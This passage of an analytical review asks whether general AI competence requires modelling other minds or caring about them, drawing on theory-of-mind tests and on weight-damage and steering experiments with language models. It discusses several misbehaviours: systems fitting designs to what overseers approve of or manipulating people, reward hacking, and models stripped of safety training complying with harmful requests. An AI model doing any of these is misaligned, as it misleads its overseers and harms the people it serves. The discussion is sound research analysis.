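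$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{n}} + \frac{2L}{3n} + \frac{1}{n}, \qquad L = \log\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

For a true probability of 0.5, $\delta = 0.1$ and goals of depth 201, this gives about 0.08, compared with 0.05 for an agent that doesn't randomise. An agent that randomises still needs the knowledge, but the knowledge is harder to extract. The agent also doesn't have to master every goal of a given depth. The original proof uses only $n$ either-or goals, and Cifuentes proves another version for goals that combine two sequences.

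In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) asked what an agent must keep in memory when something important about its situation is hidden. They prove that if two hidden conditions call for different actions at the same junction, and every nearly optimal agent is likely to pass through it, then a nearly optimal agent's memory on arrival must differ between the two conditions. For example, suppose that a robot always reaches the junction, loses 10 points for a wrong turn there, and has an average score within half a point of the best possible. If we ignore the discounting of later rewards, the probability distributions of its memory under the two conditions can overlap by at most 10%.

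Yamin and colleagues have in mind changes in how an environment works, but a porter's destination on a particular trip is also a hidden condition. If the robot should turn left when she is going to the pharmacy and right when she is going to a ward, its memory has to differ between the two cases. But a trace equivalent to "keep left" would be enough, so the memory need not represent the difference as a fact about her.

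### From an environment to the agents in it

These theorems suggest an argument that general competence requires a model of other agents. Wherever other agents affect what happens, the transition probabilities depend on what they do. Let $q(b \mid s)$ be the probability that the porter does $b$ in state $s$, and let $T$ give the results of her action and the robot's together. Then

$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b q(b \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a, b)$$

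A robot that could handle a wide range of long tasks in the hospital would have to contain a good approximation to the left-hand side, so its model would have to cover the effects of the porter's behaviour.

But the theorem recovers only the left-hand side. Suppose the robot moves forward and ends up blocked half the time. The porter might step in front of it half the time and block it whenever she does, or she might always step in front of it but block it only half the time. If the state records only whether the robot is blocked, both accounts give the same probabilities, and the robot's choices need not differ between them. The theorem also does not show that the robot represents her behaviour as the result of goals and beliefs, since it could predict what she does without attributing either to her.

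The theorem's assumptions also fit other people poorly. People learn, so over time they respond differently to the same state unless that state includes their memories. The agent in the original theorem observes the whole state, so it would then have to observe those memories. The tasks in the proof also involve only one agent. Richens and colleagues suggest that such tasks could explain abilities that other theories attribute to the complexity of social life. An agent alone in its environment could satisfy the theorem without a model of other agents.

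A better reason to represent agents as agents is that their goals often stay the same when their surroundings change. Suppose a corridor forks, and the robot can reach its destination by either branch but loses a minute if it meets the porter in one. On 18 of the last 20 trips, the porter took the left branch, which leads to the pharmacy, and on the other 2 she took the right branch, which leads to a ward. A robot that keeps a record of her movements gives "left" a probability of 0.9, and so does a robot that represents her as going to the pharmacy 90% of the time and taking the direct route.

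Now the hospital swaps the pharmacy and the ward. The record still predicts that the porter will go left, while the goal-based model predicts that she will go right. Once the porter knows about the swap, the robot with the record will take the right branch to avoid her and meet her on 90% of trips, while the robot with the goal-based model will meet her on only 10%. If the first robot keeps counting, it will need about 20 more trips before its record shows left and right equally often.

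On the first morning, though, nobody has told the porter that the pharmacy has moved, so she goes left because she believes it is still there. This time only the record predicts her turn correctly, and the goal-based model gets it wrong. To be right in both cases, a robot has to track her belief as well as her goal.

| Basis of the prediction | Before she learns of the swap | After she learns of it |
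|---|---|---|
| Her past movements | Left | Left |
| Her goal | Right | Right |
| Her goal and her belief about where the pharmacy is | Left | Right |
| What she usually does | Left | Right |

The robot could predict her just as well from a long enough record if it had watched her under every arrangement of the rooms. But with 10 starting points and 10 possible places for the pharmacy, the record would need 100 entries, and more to account for differences in what she knows, whereas a goal, a belief and a map cover all of these cases. A system that compressed the record into "she heads for wherever she thinks the pharmacy is" would have an agent model, because it would be predicting her movements from her goal and her own information.

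Richens and colleagues mention an earlier theorem, by Richens and Everitt, that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. They point out that adapting to such changes takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed environment. The porter's goals and beliefs are among the causes of her movements, so a causal model that covered new layouts would probably need something that functions as they do, though neither theorem proves this.

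### Competence without a model of people

In some demanding tasks, no other agent affects the outcome. When a program searches for a mathematical proof that a computer can check, only the program's own steps change anything, so the task doesn't require even the lowest grade of agent modelling. Predicting a protein's shape doesn't require it either.

Board games are a less clear case. A chess program that looks ahead typically assumes that its opponent will choose whichever reply is worst for the program. This is a goal-based agent model, but about the simplest possible. It attributes the same goal and the same judgement to every opponent, and it doesn't have to track what they know, because both players see the whole board. The assumption is also safe, since a plan that wins against the best replies wins against worse ones, but it gives the program no reason to set a trap that only a careless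 player would fall into. An opponent's beliefs matter much more in poker, where players hide their cards.

None of these programs is generally competent. A general system also has to follow instructions, which requires working out what whoever gave them meant.

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) nevertheless urged AI safety researchers to put more effort into powerful systems that know as little as possible about people. One of their main arguments is that people can check the work of such systems more reliably. Suppose an AI system designs a transport network for a new city, and people then review the design. If the system knows nothing about people, a design that looks good to the reviewers probably is good. If it has a detailed model of what people approve of, the design may look good only because the system has fitted it to their judgement. They compare this with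 studying past exam papers instead of the subject, which makes a high mark weaker evidence of knowledge.

They also expect that mistakes in building the system would be more dangerous. A system that models people accurately would need few changes to manipulate them. A programming error that reversed a system's objective would do more harm if the objective concerned human preferences than if it concerned solving puzzles. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer.

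Kumar and Garrabrant concede that a system without human models is hard to put to good use. Even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who set them, and a transport network for people is hard to specify without describing its users. They also acknowledge that modelling people may be the best way to perform well at many tasks.

Other alignment researchers think the loss of performance would be severe. Each bit of information about what a user wants halves the number of behaviours a system has to choose from, so picking one behaviour from 1,024 takes 10 bits. A general preference for plans with few side effects supplies only a few bits. A system that could take in enough information to do what people want across many tasks would have to understand people very well. Developers who left this understanding out would be at a disadvantage to competitors who kept it.

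How much a system learns about people depends on its task and on how its trainers assess it. A system trained on physics problems needs to learn little about people if its trainers check only its answers, but it will learn a good deal about how they think if they also judge its reasoning. For a system that sells things, judging the reasoning would make little difference to how much it learns about people, because its task already involves them.

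Overseers may find it easier to detect whether a system is reasoning about people at all than to tell helpful reasoning about people from manipulative reasoning, which is one advantage of leaving human models out. This advantage may not last, because a very capable system that started out ignorant of people could have reason to learn about them if its goals required resources they control. A system could probably be very good at some sciences without modelling people, but it is hard to see how it could be useful to them across all kinds of tasks.

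### Why predicting human text is different

Kumar and Garrabrant thought that a system trained in a virtual world would be much less likely to develop models of people than one trained on human text and video. Language models learn from human text. Such a network contains a predictive model, because its output is a set of predictions about the next word. It is harder to show whether it represents the writers as agents.

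A schoolchild's homework shows why general competence might require a model of other agents. Suppose a pupil has written that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 and that 1/4 + 1/5 = 2/9. The next sum is 2/3 + 1/4. The correct answer is 11/12, but she will probably write 3/7, because she believes that you add fractions by adding the tops and adding the bottoms. To predict her answer, a network has to keep her rule separate from the correct one, which is very close to representing a false belief.

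Other kinds of writing depend on other facts about the writer. A lawyer's letter depends on what the lawyer wants, a witness statement on what the witness saw, and an apology on what the writer thinks the reader thinks of her. Pretraining rewards any improvement in prediction, so it rewards representations of all these things.

But training rewards a language model for modelling agents only to the extent that this makes its predictions more accurate. Much writing is so conventional that familiarity with common phrases predicts it almost as well. A network might therefore learn many such regularities and model agents only where this noticeably improves its predictions. The argument is a good reason to expect language models to do some agent modelling, but it doesn't show how much of their other competence depends on it.

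### Reasoning, reading minds and concern in people

In people, general competence, the ability to model other agents, and concern for them can vary independently to some extent. Many autistic people reason very well but find it hard to work out what others think or intend. They still have some ability to do this, so they are not examples of general competence without a model of other agents. Difficulty in reading others also does not imply a lack of concern for them.

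Psychopathy is more relevant to a change of values because it involves a lack of concern. Railton cites research in which psychopaths show serious deficits in attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes for themselves and others. These deficits help explain why they struggle to keep to long-term plans. One of the studies he cites, by Olderbak and colleagues (2018), found deficits in psychopathic men's general mental ability rather than in their perception of emotions. If that is right, a person can recognise what others feel without caring much about it.

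Railton calls this evidence only suggestive, and it can't show that a lack of concern reduces general ability. Psychopathy combines callousness with impulsiveness, and impulsiveness alone could ruin a person's plans. A difference in brain development could also cause both the callousness and the loss of ability. Machiavellian people, who manipulate others but need not be impulsive, are a better test. Railton accepts that they can be quite intelligent by conventional measures and succeed for a long time by taking advantage of others.

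### Whether capable agents need to care about others

Railton nevertheless suspects that ethics and intelligence are deeply connected. He suggests that sensitivity to ethical considerations and intelligence may have common roots, in which case this sensitivity would be "not easily removed without serious impairment of other aspects of general intelligence". If designers could instead add it to a finished intelligence, they could presumably remove it again without such impairment.

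His argument starts from an infant's need to predict the people around it. An infant that assumed everyone shared its point of view would often be wrong, so it learns to represent what others want and believe. The same representations later allow a child to recognise that an action harms someone, or that the harm was an accident. Children with a better theory of mind form better relations with their peers, even after researchers control for other abilities. By age three or four, children will resist an authority's rule if they think it unduly harmful or unfair.

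Railton cites the good regulator theorem of 1970 to connect prediction with successful action. He takes it to show that controlling a system optimally requires a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem shows much less, because the "model" it guarantees could be a rule that prescribes the same action in every state. Their own theorem supports Railton better here, but it does not establish whether the model represents agents as agents.

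Railton also offers informal evidence that moral judgement draws on agent models. Most of his students say one should not push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people, and 70% to 80% say they would trust a roommate less if the roommate had pushed the man. They usually say their trust would not change if the roommate had instead pulled a lever to send the trolley down a side track, where it killed one worker. Railton infers that people judge an action partly by imagining what sort of person would do it.

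All this supports the claim that ethical sensitivity requires a model of other agents, since a system that couldn't model them would fail to recognise many harms. It doesn't follow that modelling other agents requires ethical sensitivity.

Railton's definition of ethical sensitivity also includes responding appropriately to what one detects. He thinks an artificial system could do this without feelings, by modelling others' internal states and giving their goals intrinsic weight in its decisions. Giving others' goals intrinsic weight amounts to caring about them, even without any feeling.

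Peter Railton's case for giving weight to others' goals rests mainly on cooperation. He notes that a two-year-old child working alone is about as good at solving problems as a chimpanzee of the same age. But two-year-olds spontaneously join in shared tasks and divide the rewards, and this kind of cooperation makes language and culture possible. People who exploit others depend on a community that more trusting people maintain. In experimental games about trust, no known community mainly follows the purely self-interested strategy, and the communities that work together best depart furthest from it. Railton expects machines to benefit from cooperation too. Self-driving cars would learn to drive safely much faster if they shared their data than if each used its data for its own advantage. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in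 AI Systems* (2020), he says a robot that could work well with others would be able to recognise people's interests and take them into account.

An agent can take others' interests into account simply because this serves its own goals. A selfish self-driving car would share its data with other cars if it expected to gain more in return. It would need a good model of the other cars to do this, but it wouldn't need to care about them. Such cooperation tends to break down when nobody is watching or when one party no longer needs the rest, so a group whose members care about one another may well achieve more in the long run. Caring would then benefit the group, but each member could still be competent without it.

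Railton's evidence that competence requires recognising other agents is therefore much stronger than his evidence that it requires caring about them. The evidence about caring is weaker still for language models, because they have already learned from text produced by centuries of human cooperation. His argument gives no reason to think a model would lose this knowledge if further training made it less cooperative.

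## What happens when a language model's handling of other minds is altered

If a language model's other abilities depend on its capacity to model agents, damaging that capacity should impair them too. Researchers can test this by altering a network's internals and measuring what else changes. One group damaged the weights that matter most for working out what people believe. Another changed how readily models attribute minds to things. Both groups relied on standard tests of theory of mind, but researchers disagree about what those tests measure.

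### Stories about mistaken people

Most of the tests come from child psychology. In one story, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it, reads the label. The tester asks what is in the bag and what Sam believes is in it. The right answers are popcorn and chocolate, but a child who can't distinguish Sam's belief from the facts will say popcorn both times.

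The psychologist Michal Kosinski had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, continue this story. After a sentence in which Sam opens the bag and looks inside, the model gave "popcorn" a probability of 100%. After "She believes that the bag is full of", it gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%. Kosinski concluded that the best models handled such tasks about as well as nine-year-olds.

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) gave GPT-3.5 a story about Sam and a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and changed details that should change what Sam believes is inside. When the bag was transparent, the model still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%. The probability was 98% when Sam could not read, 97% when a trusted friend had told her to ignore the label, and 87% when Sam had filled the bag and written the label herself. In another story, Mark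 moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that John would think the cat was still in the basket, but it also gave a probability of 99% to Mark thinking so, although Mark had moved the cat himself. For one prompt about the transparent bag, an extra space between two sentences changed the likelier answer from popcorn to chocolate.

Ullman argues that such failures should outweigh a high average score. If a machine answers a hundred multiplication problems like 5 × 5 correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers instead of learning to multiply. Ullman tested GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, so his results are now mainly of historical interest, but good scores are still hard to interpret.

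*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) traces much of the dispute to a confusion between whether a model gives the same answers as people and whether it reaches them by the same kind of computation. Studies that credit models with theory of mind mostly address the first question. For example, GPT-4 solved 75% of Kosinski's tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. Sceptics alter the stories to investigate how models reach their answers. The paper compares a model that passes the standard stories with a robot programmed to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot would pass a classic test of whether an animal recognises itself in a mirror, but nobody would conclude that it recognised itself.

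Altered stories have a weakness too, because they may test general reasoning more than theory of mind. A model may fail the transparent bag story because it doesn't understand how transparent plastic works. Developers may also train new versions on published test questions, which raises the scores without changing how the model reasons about people.

All this makes scores harder to interpret after someone alters a model. If the score stays the same, the model may have been relying on a familiar pattern that the alteration didn't affect. If it falls, the model may have become worse at following stories in general, including those that don't involve anyone's beliefs.

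### Damaging the most sensitive weights

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked for the weights that matter most to theory of mind. They wrote a set of false-belief stories and calculated how strongly the model's error on the final word of each story depended on each weight. If $g_{ij}$ is the slope of the error on story $j$ as weight $i$ changes, the sensitivity of that weight is approximately

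$$F_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} g_{ij}^2$$

Squaring matters because a trained model's slopes are positive for some stories and negative for others, so they average out to nearly zero. Wu and colleagues selected the most sensitive weights in each part of the network. When they altered all of these, the model also became much worse at predicting ordinary text. So they ran the same calculation on a large collection of web pages and dropped any selected weights that were also important there. They then replaced each weight still selected with the average of the unselected weights in its part of the network.

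Altering as little as 0.001% of a model's weights, or about 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, was enough to lower theory-of-mind scores. The test has eight kinds of story. In two, a character holds a false belief. For example, James leaves his keys in a drawer, and his wife moves them to a cabinet while he is out. The other six are controls in which the character is not mistaken, for instance because James watches her move the keys. Llama-3-8B's average score over all eight kinds fell from 61.7% to 49.0%. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose from 6.1 to 7.5.

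Most of the models also scored lower on MMLU, and they became worse at repeating a passage word for word, especially a long one. The MMLU losses were larger in subjects such as business ethics, moral scenarios and logical fallacies than in global facts and high-school mathematics, where some scores rose. Wu and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that the weights matter for the kind of higher-order reasoning that theory of mind involves. But questions about moral scenarios and fallacies, unlike many factual questions, also tend to require careful reading of a described situation.

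Their explanation for the damage concerns attention, the mechanism by which a network draws on earlier words when it processes the current one. The network computes a query vector $q$ for the current word and a key vector $k$ for each earlier word. The score

$$q \cdot k = |q|\,|k|\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors, determines how much the current word draws on the earlier one. Fourteen of the fifteen models record the order of words by rotating these vectors through angles that depend on each word's position, a method called rotary position encoding. Some components of the vectors rotate quickly from word to word and others slowly. In these models, the sensitive weights cluster around the components with the strongest activity.

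The shares of attention that a word gives to the text before it add up to 1. When little of that text is relevant, most of the attention goes to a marker at the start. At the positions where the damage disturbed this pattern, the average angle between the query and the marker's key grew from 66.5° to 69.2°, and both vectors became slightly shorter. With those averages, the marker's attention score falls by about a fifth, from 21.8 to 17.7. The attention that the marker loses goes to other words, where it does harm. In Llama-3-8B, one component that had concentrated on words such as "the" and "of" shifted to commas.

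### Whether the damage is specific to theory of mind

A model could lose MMLU points along with theory of mind either because general competence requires theory of mind or because both rely on the same machinery for keeping track of a text. The repetition task favours the second explanation, since copying out a passage involves no reasoning about minds.

The control stories are better evidence. A model can answer most of them by reporting where the keys are or what is in the bag, so damage to its ability to represent mistaken beliefs should have little effect on its answers. The figures below are averages of the scores Wu and colleagues report.

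| Model | False-belief stories, before → after | Control stories, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 57% → 26% | 63% → 57% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 78% → 80% | 55% → 42% |
| Qwen2-7B | 39% → 39% | 73% → 51% |
| All 14 models with rotary encoding | 41% → 32% | 63% → 50% |

The results for Llama-3-8B fit the idea of specific damage well. But the instruction-trained version, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, lost 13 points on the controls and none on the false-belief stories. Across the 14 models, scores on both kinds of story fell by about a fifth. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's scores were also odd before the damage, when it was right 68% of the time if James was out of the room but only 19% of the time if he watched the keys move. This resembles Ullman's result with Mark and the cat, and suggests that the model had learned where characters in such stories usually look.

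Wu and colleagues also altered equal numbers of randomly chosen weights, which had virtually no effect on either theory of mind or perplexity. This rules out the possibility that altering any set of weights of that size would have the same effect as altering the sensitive ones. It doesn't show that the sensitive weights are specific to theory of mind, because altering weights needed to follow any text would also have a greater effect than altering random ones. The comparison may also be uneven, because the sensitive weights in the attention mechanism were unusually large. Replacing them with an average changed them a great deal, while a typical random weight is probably already close to the average. A more informative control would select weights by their importance to a task without people, such as tracking a ball through a series of boxes, and check whether altering those lowered theory-of-mind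 scores just as much.

The reported effect is probably somewhat inflated, because Wu and colleagues tried about 25 settings for each model and reported the one with the largest drop in theory of mind. Even so, they found no setting that lowered the score of the fifteenth model, Jamba-1.5-Mini, which does not use rotary position encoding. In the reported setting, its score rose from 61.8% to 63.4%. The vulnerability therefore seems to come from rotary encoding, and the experiment gives little support to the idea that general competence needs theory of mind. Training that happened to disturb the same weights could lower both theory of mind and general competence, whatever values it was meant to teach.

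### Saying that something has a mind

Training a model to deny that it has feelings or consciousness might weaken its theory of mind, since people's ability to think about their own mental states is part of their ability to think about those of others. Kim, Street and colleagues tested this in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026), using Llama-3-8B and two Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They altered the models' internal activations to remove the effect of safety training, then compared the answers with those of the unaltered models.

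One questionnaire asked models to rate from 0 to 10 how much, for instance, a cheetah experiences emotions or the ocean has consciousness. When the effect of safety training was removed, the average rating rose by 2.28 points for chatbots, 2.13 for other technology, 2.32 for things like mountains and the wind, and 1.62 for animals. Ratings of humans rose by only 0.74, a borderline result. The models also attributed more consciousness, agency and soul to themselves. Kim and colleagues had identified the effect of safety training using requests that were mostly about malicious acts such as cyberattacks, and hardly any concerned the minds of machines. Safety training therefore seems to make models less inclined to attribute minds as a side effect of teaching them to refuse harmful requests.

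Kim and colleagues used three tests of theory of mind. In MoToMQA, the model judges whether statements about characters' thoughts are true, including thoughts about other people's thoughts. HI-ToM uses stories in which people move objects between containers, sometimes while telling each other different things. In one SimpleToM story, Sarah puts a can of soup in her basket, unaware that the can contains broken glass, and the model predicts whether she will pay for it or report it. The ranges in the table are calculated from the standard errors in the paper.

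| Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| MoToMQA | +2.4 | −5.0 to +9.7 |
| HI-ToM | −4.2 | −9.1 to +0.8 |
| SimpleToM | +0.8 | −2.4 to +3.9 |
| MMLU | +2.1 | −1.1 to +5.4 |

None of the changes is statistically significant, but that doesn't prove that the abilities stayed the same. The HI-ToM results are compatible with no loss and also with a loss of 9 points, which would matter. Kim and colleagues report a p-value of .063 for HI-ToM, meaning that a change at least this large would turn up about 6% of the time if the alteration had no real effect. To show that an ability is intact, researchers would have to choose in advance the smallest loss they cared about, say 3 points, and run enough questions to rule it out. MoToMQA has only 70 questions on mental states, so one answer changes a model's score by 1.4 points.

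Several results suggest that the fall on HI-ToM was mostly due to chance. Correcting for the number of comparisons raises the p-value from .063 to .567. When the models answered without writing out their reasoning first, their HI-ToM score rose by 2 points instead. The same group later repeated the test, also without written reasoning, and the score changed by 0.2 points, with a range of −1.8 to +2.1.

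Kim and colleagues conclude that mind-attribution and theory of mind are separable, and the evidence is fairly good for models of this size. The experiment also shows that values can change a lot without much loss of knowledge. The unaltered models refused over 90% of harmful requests, and the altered ones complied with most of them, yet their MMLU scores did not noticeably fall. The experiment changed what the models refuse and what they say has a mind, but it didn't separately change how much they care about others, so it can't show whether a model that stopped caring about people would become worse at predicting them.

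### Angles between internal directions

Kim and colleagues also looked for the separation inside Llama-3-8B. A network's activations at one layer form a long list of numbers, which define a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The group took the average difference between the activations for two contrasting sets of responses and called it a direction. The safety direction runs from complying with harmful requests to refusing them. The mind-attribution direction runs from denying that things such as robots and animals have mental states to affirming that they do. The theory-of-mind direction runs from wrong to right conclusions about characters in stories.

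Two directions at 90° are unrelated. If the angle is wider, moving along one means moving backwards along the other. In the last of the network's 32 layers, the angle between the safety and mind-attribution directions rose from 97° in the base model to 122° in the fine-tuned one, while the angle between safety and theory of mind fell from 85° to 77°. Fine-tuning had therefore made the model's internal representation of saying that a robot has a mind rather like that of complying with a harmful request, and had moved theory of mind slightly toward safety.

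The contrast is unusually large in the last layer. Averaged over all layers, the cosine between safety and mind-attribution fell by 0.167, less than half the fall in the last layer, and the cosine between safety and theory of mind rose by only 0.001. Replacing the mental states with physical properties, such as the durability of a robot, produced no significant shift, so the effect does not come from mentioning robots.

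These measurements agree with the test scores but add less evidence than they seem to. They come from a single model. Neighbouring layers are very similar, so treating the 32 layers as separate observations overstates the certainty of the results. A direction that separates right from wrong conclusions about characters may also partly represent correctness in general.

### Steering models to say they are conscious

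In a July 2026 follow-up, *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues steered the same three models toward claiming consciousness and asked them 95 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion. On a scale from −1 to +1, the models' average answer on life after death rose from −0.73 to +0.53, close to the human average of +0.61. Their answers about feelings, hope, freedom and moral values also became more like people's. The "values" category has only five questions, four of them about making sacrifices for a loved one.

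If the models adopted new moral and religious views because they had begun to assert their own consciousness, changing a single disposition can change many others. But steering may only have made the models more inclined to say yes, as their ratings of minds suggest.

| What the models rated | Before steering | After steering | Human respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 6.95 | 2.57 |
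| Other technology | 1.88 | 6.82 | 1.86 |
| Mountains, wind and the like | 2.26 | 6.99 | 2.36 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.11 | not asked |

After steering, the models rate everything at about 7, attributing nearly as much of a mind to television sets and cars as to people. Their ratings are much further from human opinion than before for everything except animals.

The same thing happened with 13 questions about the supernatural, on a scale where 2 means "probably does exist". Vampires, witches and werewolves had the lowest scores before steering and rose the most, while hypnotism had the highest score and rose the least. Adding the changes to the starting scores puts all 13 between 2.05 and 2.16, with vampires level with hypnotism. A new belief in a spiritual world would presumably not produce such uniform scores, because a believer would still find some of these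 things more plausible than others. A shift to a more human persona doesn't explain the pattern either, since few people think that vampires probably exist.

The survey results are harder to judge, partly because of how Kim and colleagues measure closeness to human opinion. They use the KL divergence between people's answers and the model's:

$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{m_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of people who choose option $i$ and $m_i$ is the model's probability of choosing it. Suppose 60% of people answer yes to some question and a model answers no 99% of the time. The divergence is 2.09. If steering made the model answer at random, the divergence would fall to 0.02, and the model would seem to have acquired human opinions. Some of the reported improvement may therefore come from answers that are merely less extreme.

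Two facts count against a simple tendency to agree. The survey includes statements with opposite meanings, such as "I'm always optimistic about my future" and "I hardly ever expect things to go my way", and a model that agreed with everything would endorse both. Kim and colleagues score such statements in opposite directions and report that answers across all the items moved in a positive direction. If that holds for the pessimistic statements on their own, agreement alone can't be the cause. The steered models' scores on true-or-false questions about the facts of a story also fell by only 0.5 points, which would be surprising if they had started to answer "true" to everything.

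The most likely explanation is a narrower tendency to give mildly affirmative answers when there is no text to check them against. This would account for the ratings of minds and the supernatural, and for at least part of the change on religion. Kim and colleagues report no control for it. One could test this by asking the steered models absurd rating questions unrelated to minds, such as how edible the average mountain is. If those ratings also rose to about 7, the models would not have acquired any new views about minds.

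The follow-up also weakens the claim that theory of mind is unaffected. According to its abstract, the shifts occur without impairing theory of mind, but in the detailed results steering lowered HI-ToM scores by 6.8 points (95% range −10.1 to −3.5). MoToMQA fell by 4.3 points and MMLU by 2.1, neither significantly. The MMLU figure is weak evidence of intact knowledge because Kim and colleagues chose the steering strength to keep MMLU within 4 points of its original level. HI-ToM stories are long and involve many moved objects, so the steered models may have become worse at keeping track of a text, as the damaged models in Wu and colleagues' experiment did. Steering equally hard in an arbitrary direction would show how much of the loss came from the claims of consciousness.

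Kim and colleagues add that when they began the study, suppressing claims of consciousness lowered theory-of-mind scores in every model they examined, and that this changed with each new release. They give no figures for the earlier models. If they are right, developers have since learned to suppress these claims without impairing theory of mind, and a loss of theory of mind in one generation of models is weak evidence that the next will show the same loss.

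## How the size and method of a change determine what is lost

Kim and colleagues chose a steering strength that lowered their models' MMLU scores by no more than 4 points. Stronger steering would presumably have lowered the scores more, and another way of changing the models might have lowered them less. To compare methods, researchers need to measure how much each one changes a model, and they usually use KL divergence.

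### The price of a new answer

For a given prompt, let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the original model gives answer $y$, and $\pi(y)$ the probability after training. The divergence of the new model from the old is

$$D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The KL divergence of the new model from the old one is zero when each answer is as likely from the new model as from the old one, and it grows as the new model favours answers that the old one seldom gave. The unit is the nat when the calculation uses natural logarithms. Researchers average the result over many prompts.

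In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, trainers look for the model that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ and $\beta$ sets how heavily movement counts against the model. To solve this, define a candidate model

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Substituting it into the objective and collecting terms gives $J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Since $Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$ and a divergence is never negative, $J$ is greatest when $\pi = \pi^*$. Ideal training therefore multiplies each answer's old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

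Suppose a model has three possible answers to a prompt, A, B and C, which earn rewards of 0, 1 and 3.

| Model | A | B | C | Average reward | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Trained with β = 1 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| Trained with β = 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 2.07 | 2.21 |

With β = 1, training multiplies C's probability by about 20 before rescaling, but C started so low that it reaches only 12%. Halving β squares the multiplier to about 400, which makes C the most common answer and the divergence seven times as large.

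Suppose trainers want the model to give only answers from some set, and it originally gave those answers with total probability $p$. The divergence from the original model is smallest if the answers keep their relative proportions. Each answer's probability then grows by a factor of $1/p$, so the divergence is $-\ln p$. This is 1.24 nats if the model always gives B, 4.61 if it always gives C, and 13.8 if it always gives an answer that it originally gave once in a million times. Rarer answers require a larger divergence, but an answer that was originally ten times rarer adds only 2.3 nats. If Marks and colleagues are right that a base model can already express many characters, training it to favour one of them should require only a small divergence.

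Divergence measures how much a model's outputs change, not how important the change is. Suppose training makes a model lie in response to one prompt in a thousand, with a divergence of 5 nats on those prompts. The average divergence across all prompts is only 0.005 nats. A slightly warmer tone that produces a divergence of half a nat on every prompt has an average a hundred times as large, though most people would consider it a much smaller change of values.

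Developers first used the penalty to keep training stable and to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns high rewards without doing what its trainers wanted. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this kind of over-optimisation in 2022. In the example, suppose C is really worth −1 and the reward of 3 was a scoring error. The average true worth of the model's answers rises from 0.28 to 0.35 at β = 1, then falls to −0.28 at β = 0.5. This fall need not involve any forgetting, because the model has become better at earning a mistaken reward. But Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal point out in *RL's Razor* (2025) that practitioners noticed the penalty also reduced forgetting.

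### Why learning one thing damages another

Every weight in a neural network contributes to many outputs, so a training step that corrects an answer about immigration also slightly changes the answers about algebra. If the new data contains no algebra, nothing corrects those changes, and they can accumulate into catastrophic forgetting. Mixing old material into the training data helps because it supplies the missing corrections.

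Equally large changes to the weights can do very different amounts of damage. If training changes the weights by a small amount $\Delta\theta$, the model's divergence from its former self on some old task is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta\theta^{\mathsf T} F\, \Delta\theta$$

Here $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's output probabilities on that task respond to movement in each direction. The stronger the response, the higher the curvature. Moving the weights by 0.1 does 0.5 nats of damage in a direction with curvature 100, but only 0.00005 nats in a direction with curvature 0.01. The sensitivity scores that Wu and colleagues used to find the weights behind theory of mind were estimates of the diagonal entries of such a matrix, which helps explain how altering 0.001% of a model's weights could do so much harm.

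### Whether divergence predicts forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting regardless of the training method. They started with a network small enough to train hundreds of times. They first trained it to classify pictures of clothing and to label handwritten digits as even or odd by outputting any digit of the correct type. For a picture of a 4, for example, 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

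| Measure of change | Share of the variation in forgetting it accounts for |
|---|---|
| Divergence on the digit task, averaged over the original model's answers | 96% |
| Divergence on the digit task, averaged over the new model's answers | 93% |
| Change in weights, weighted by curvature on the clothing task | 58% |
| Change in internal activations (best of two measures) | 55% |
| Sum of all changes in weights | 34% |

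The top row reverses the roles of the two models in the formula for $D$. That version grows when the new model has nearly stopped giving answers that the original often gave, which may be why it predicts forgetting slightly better.

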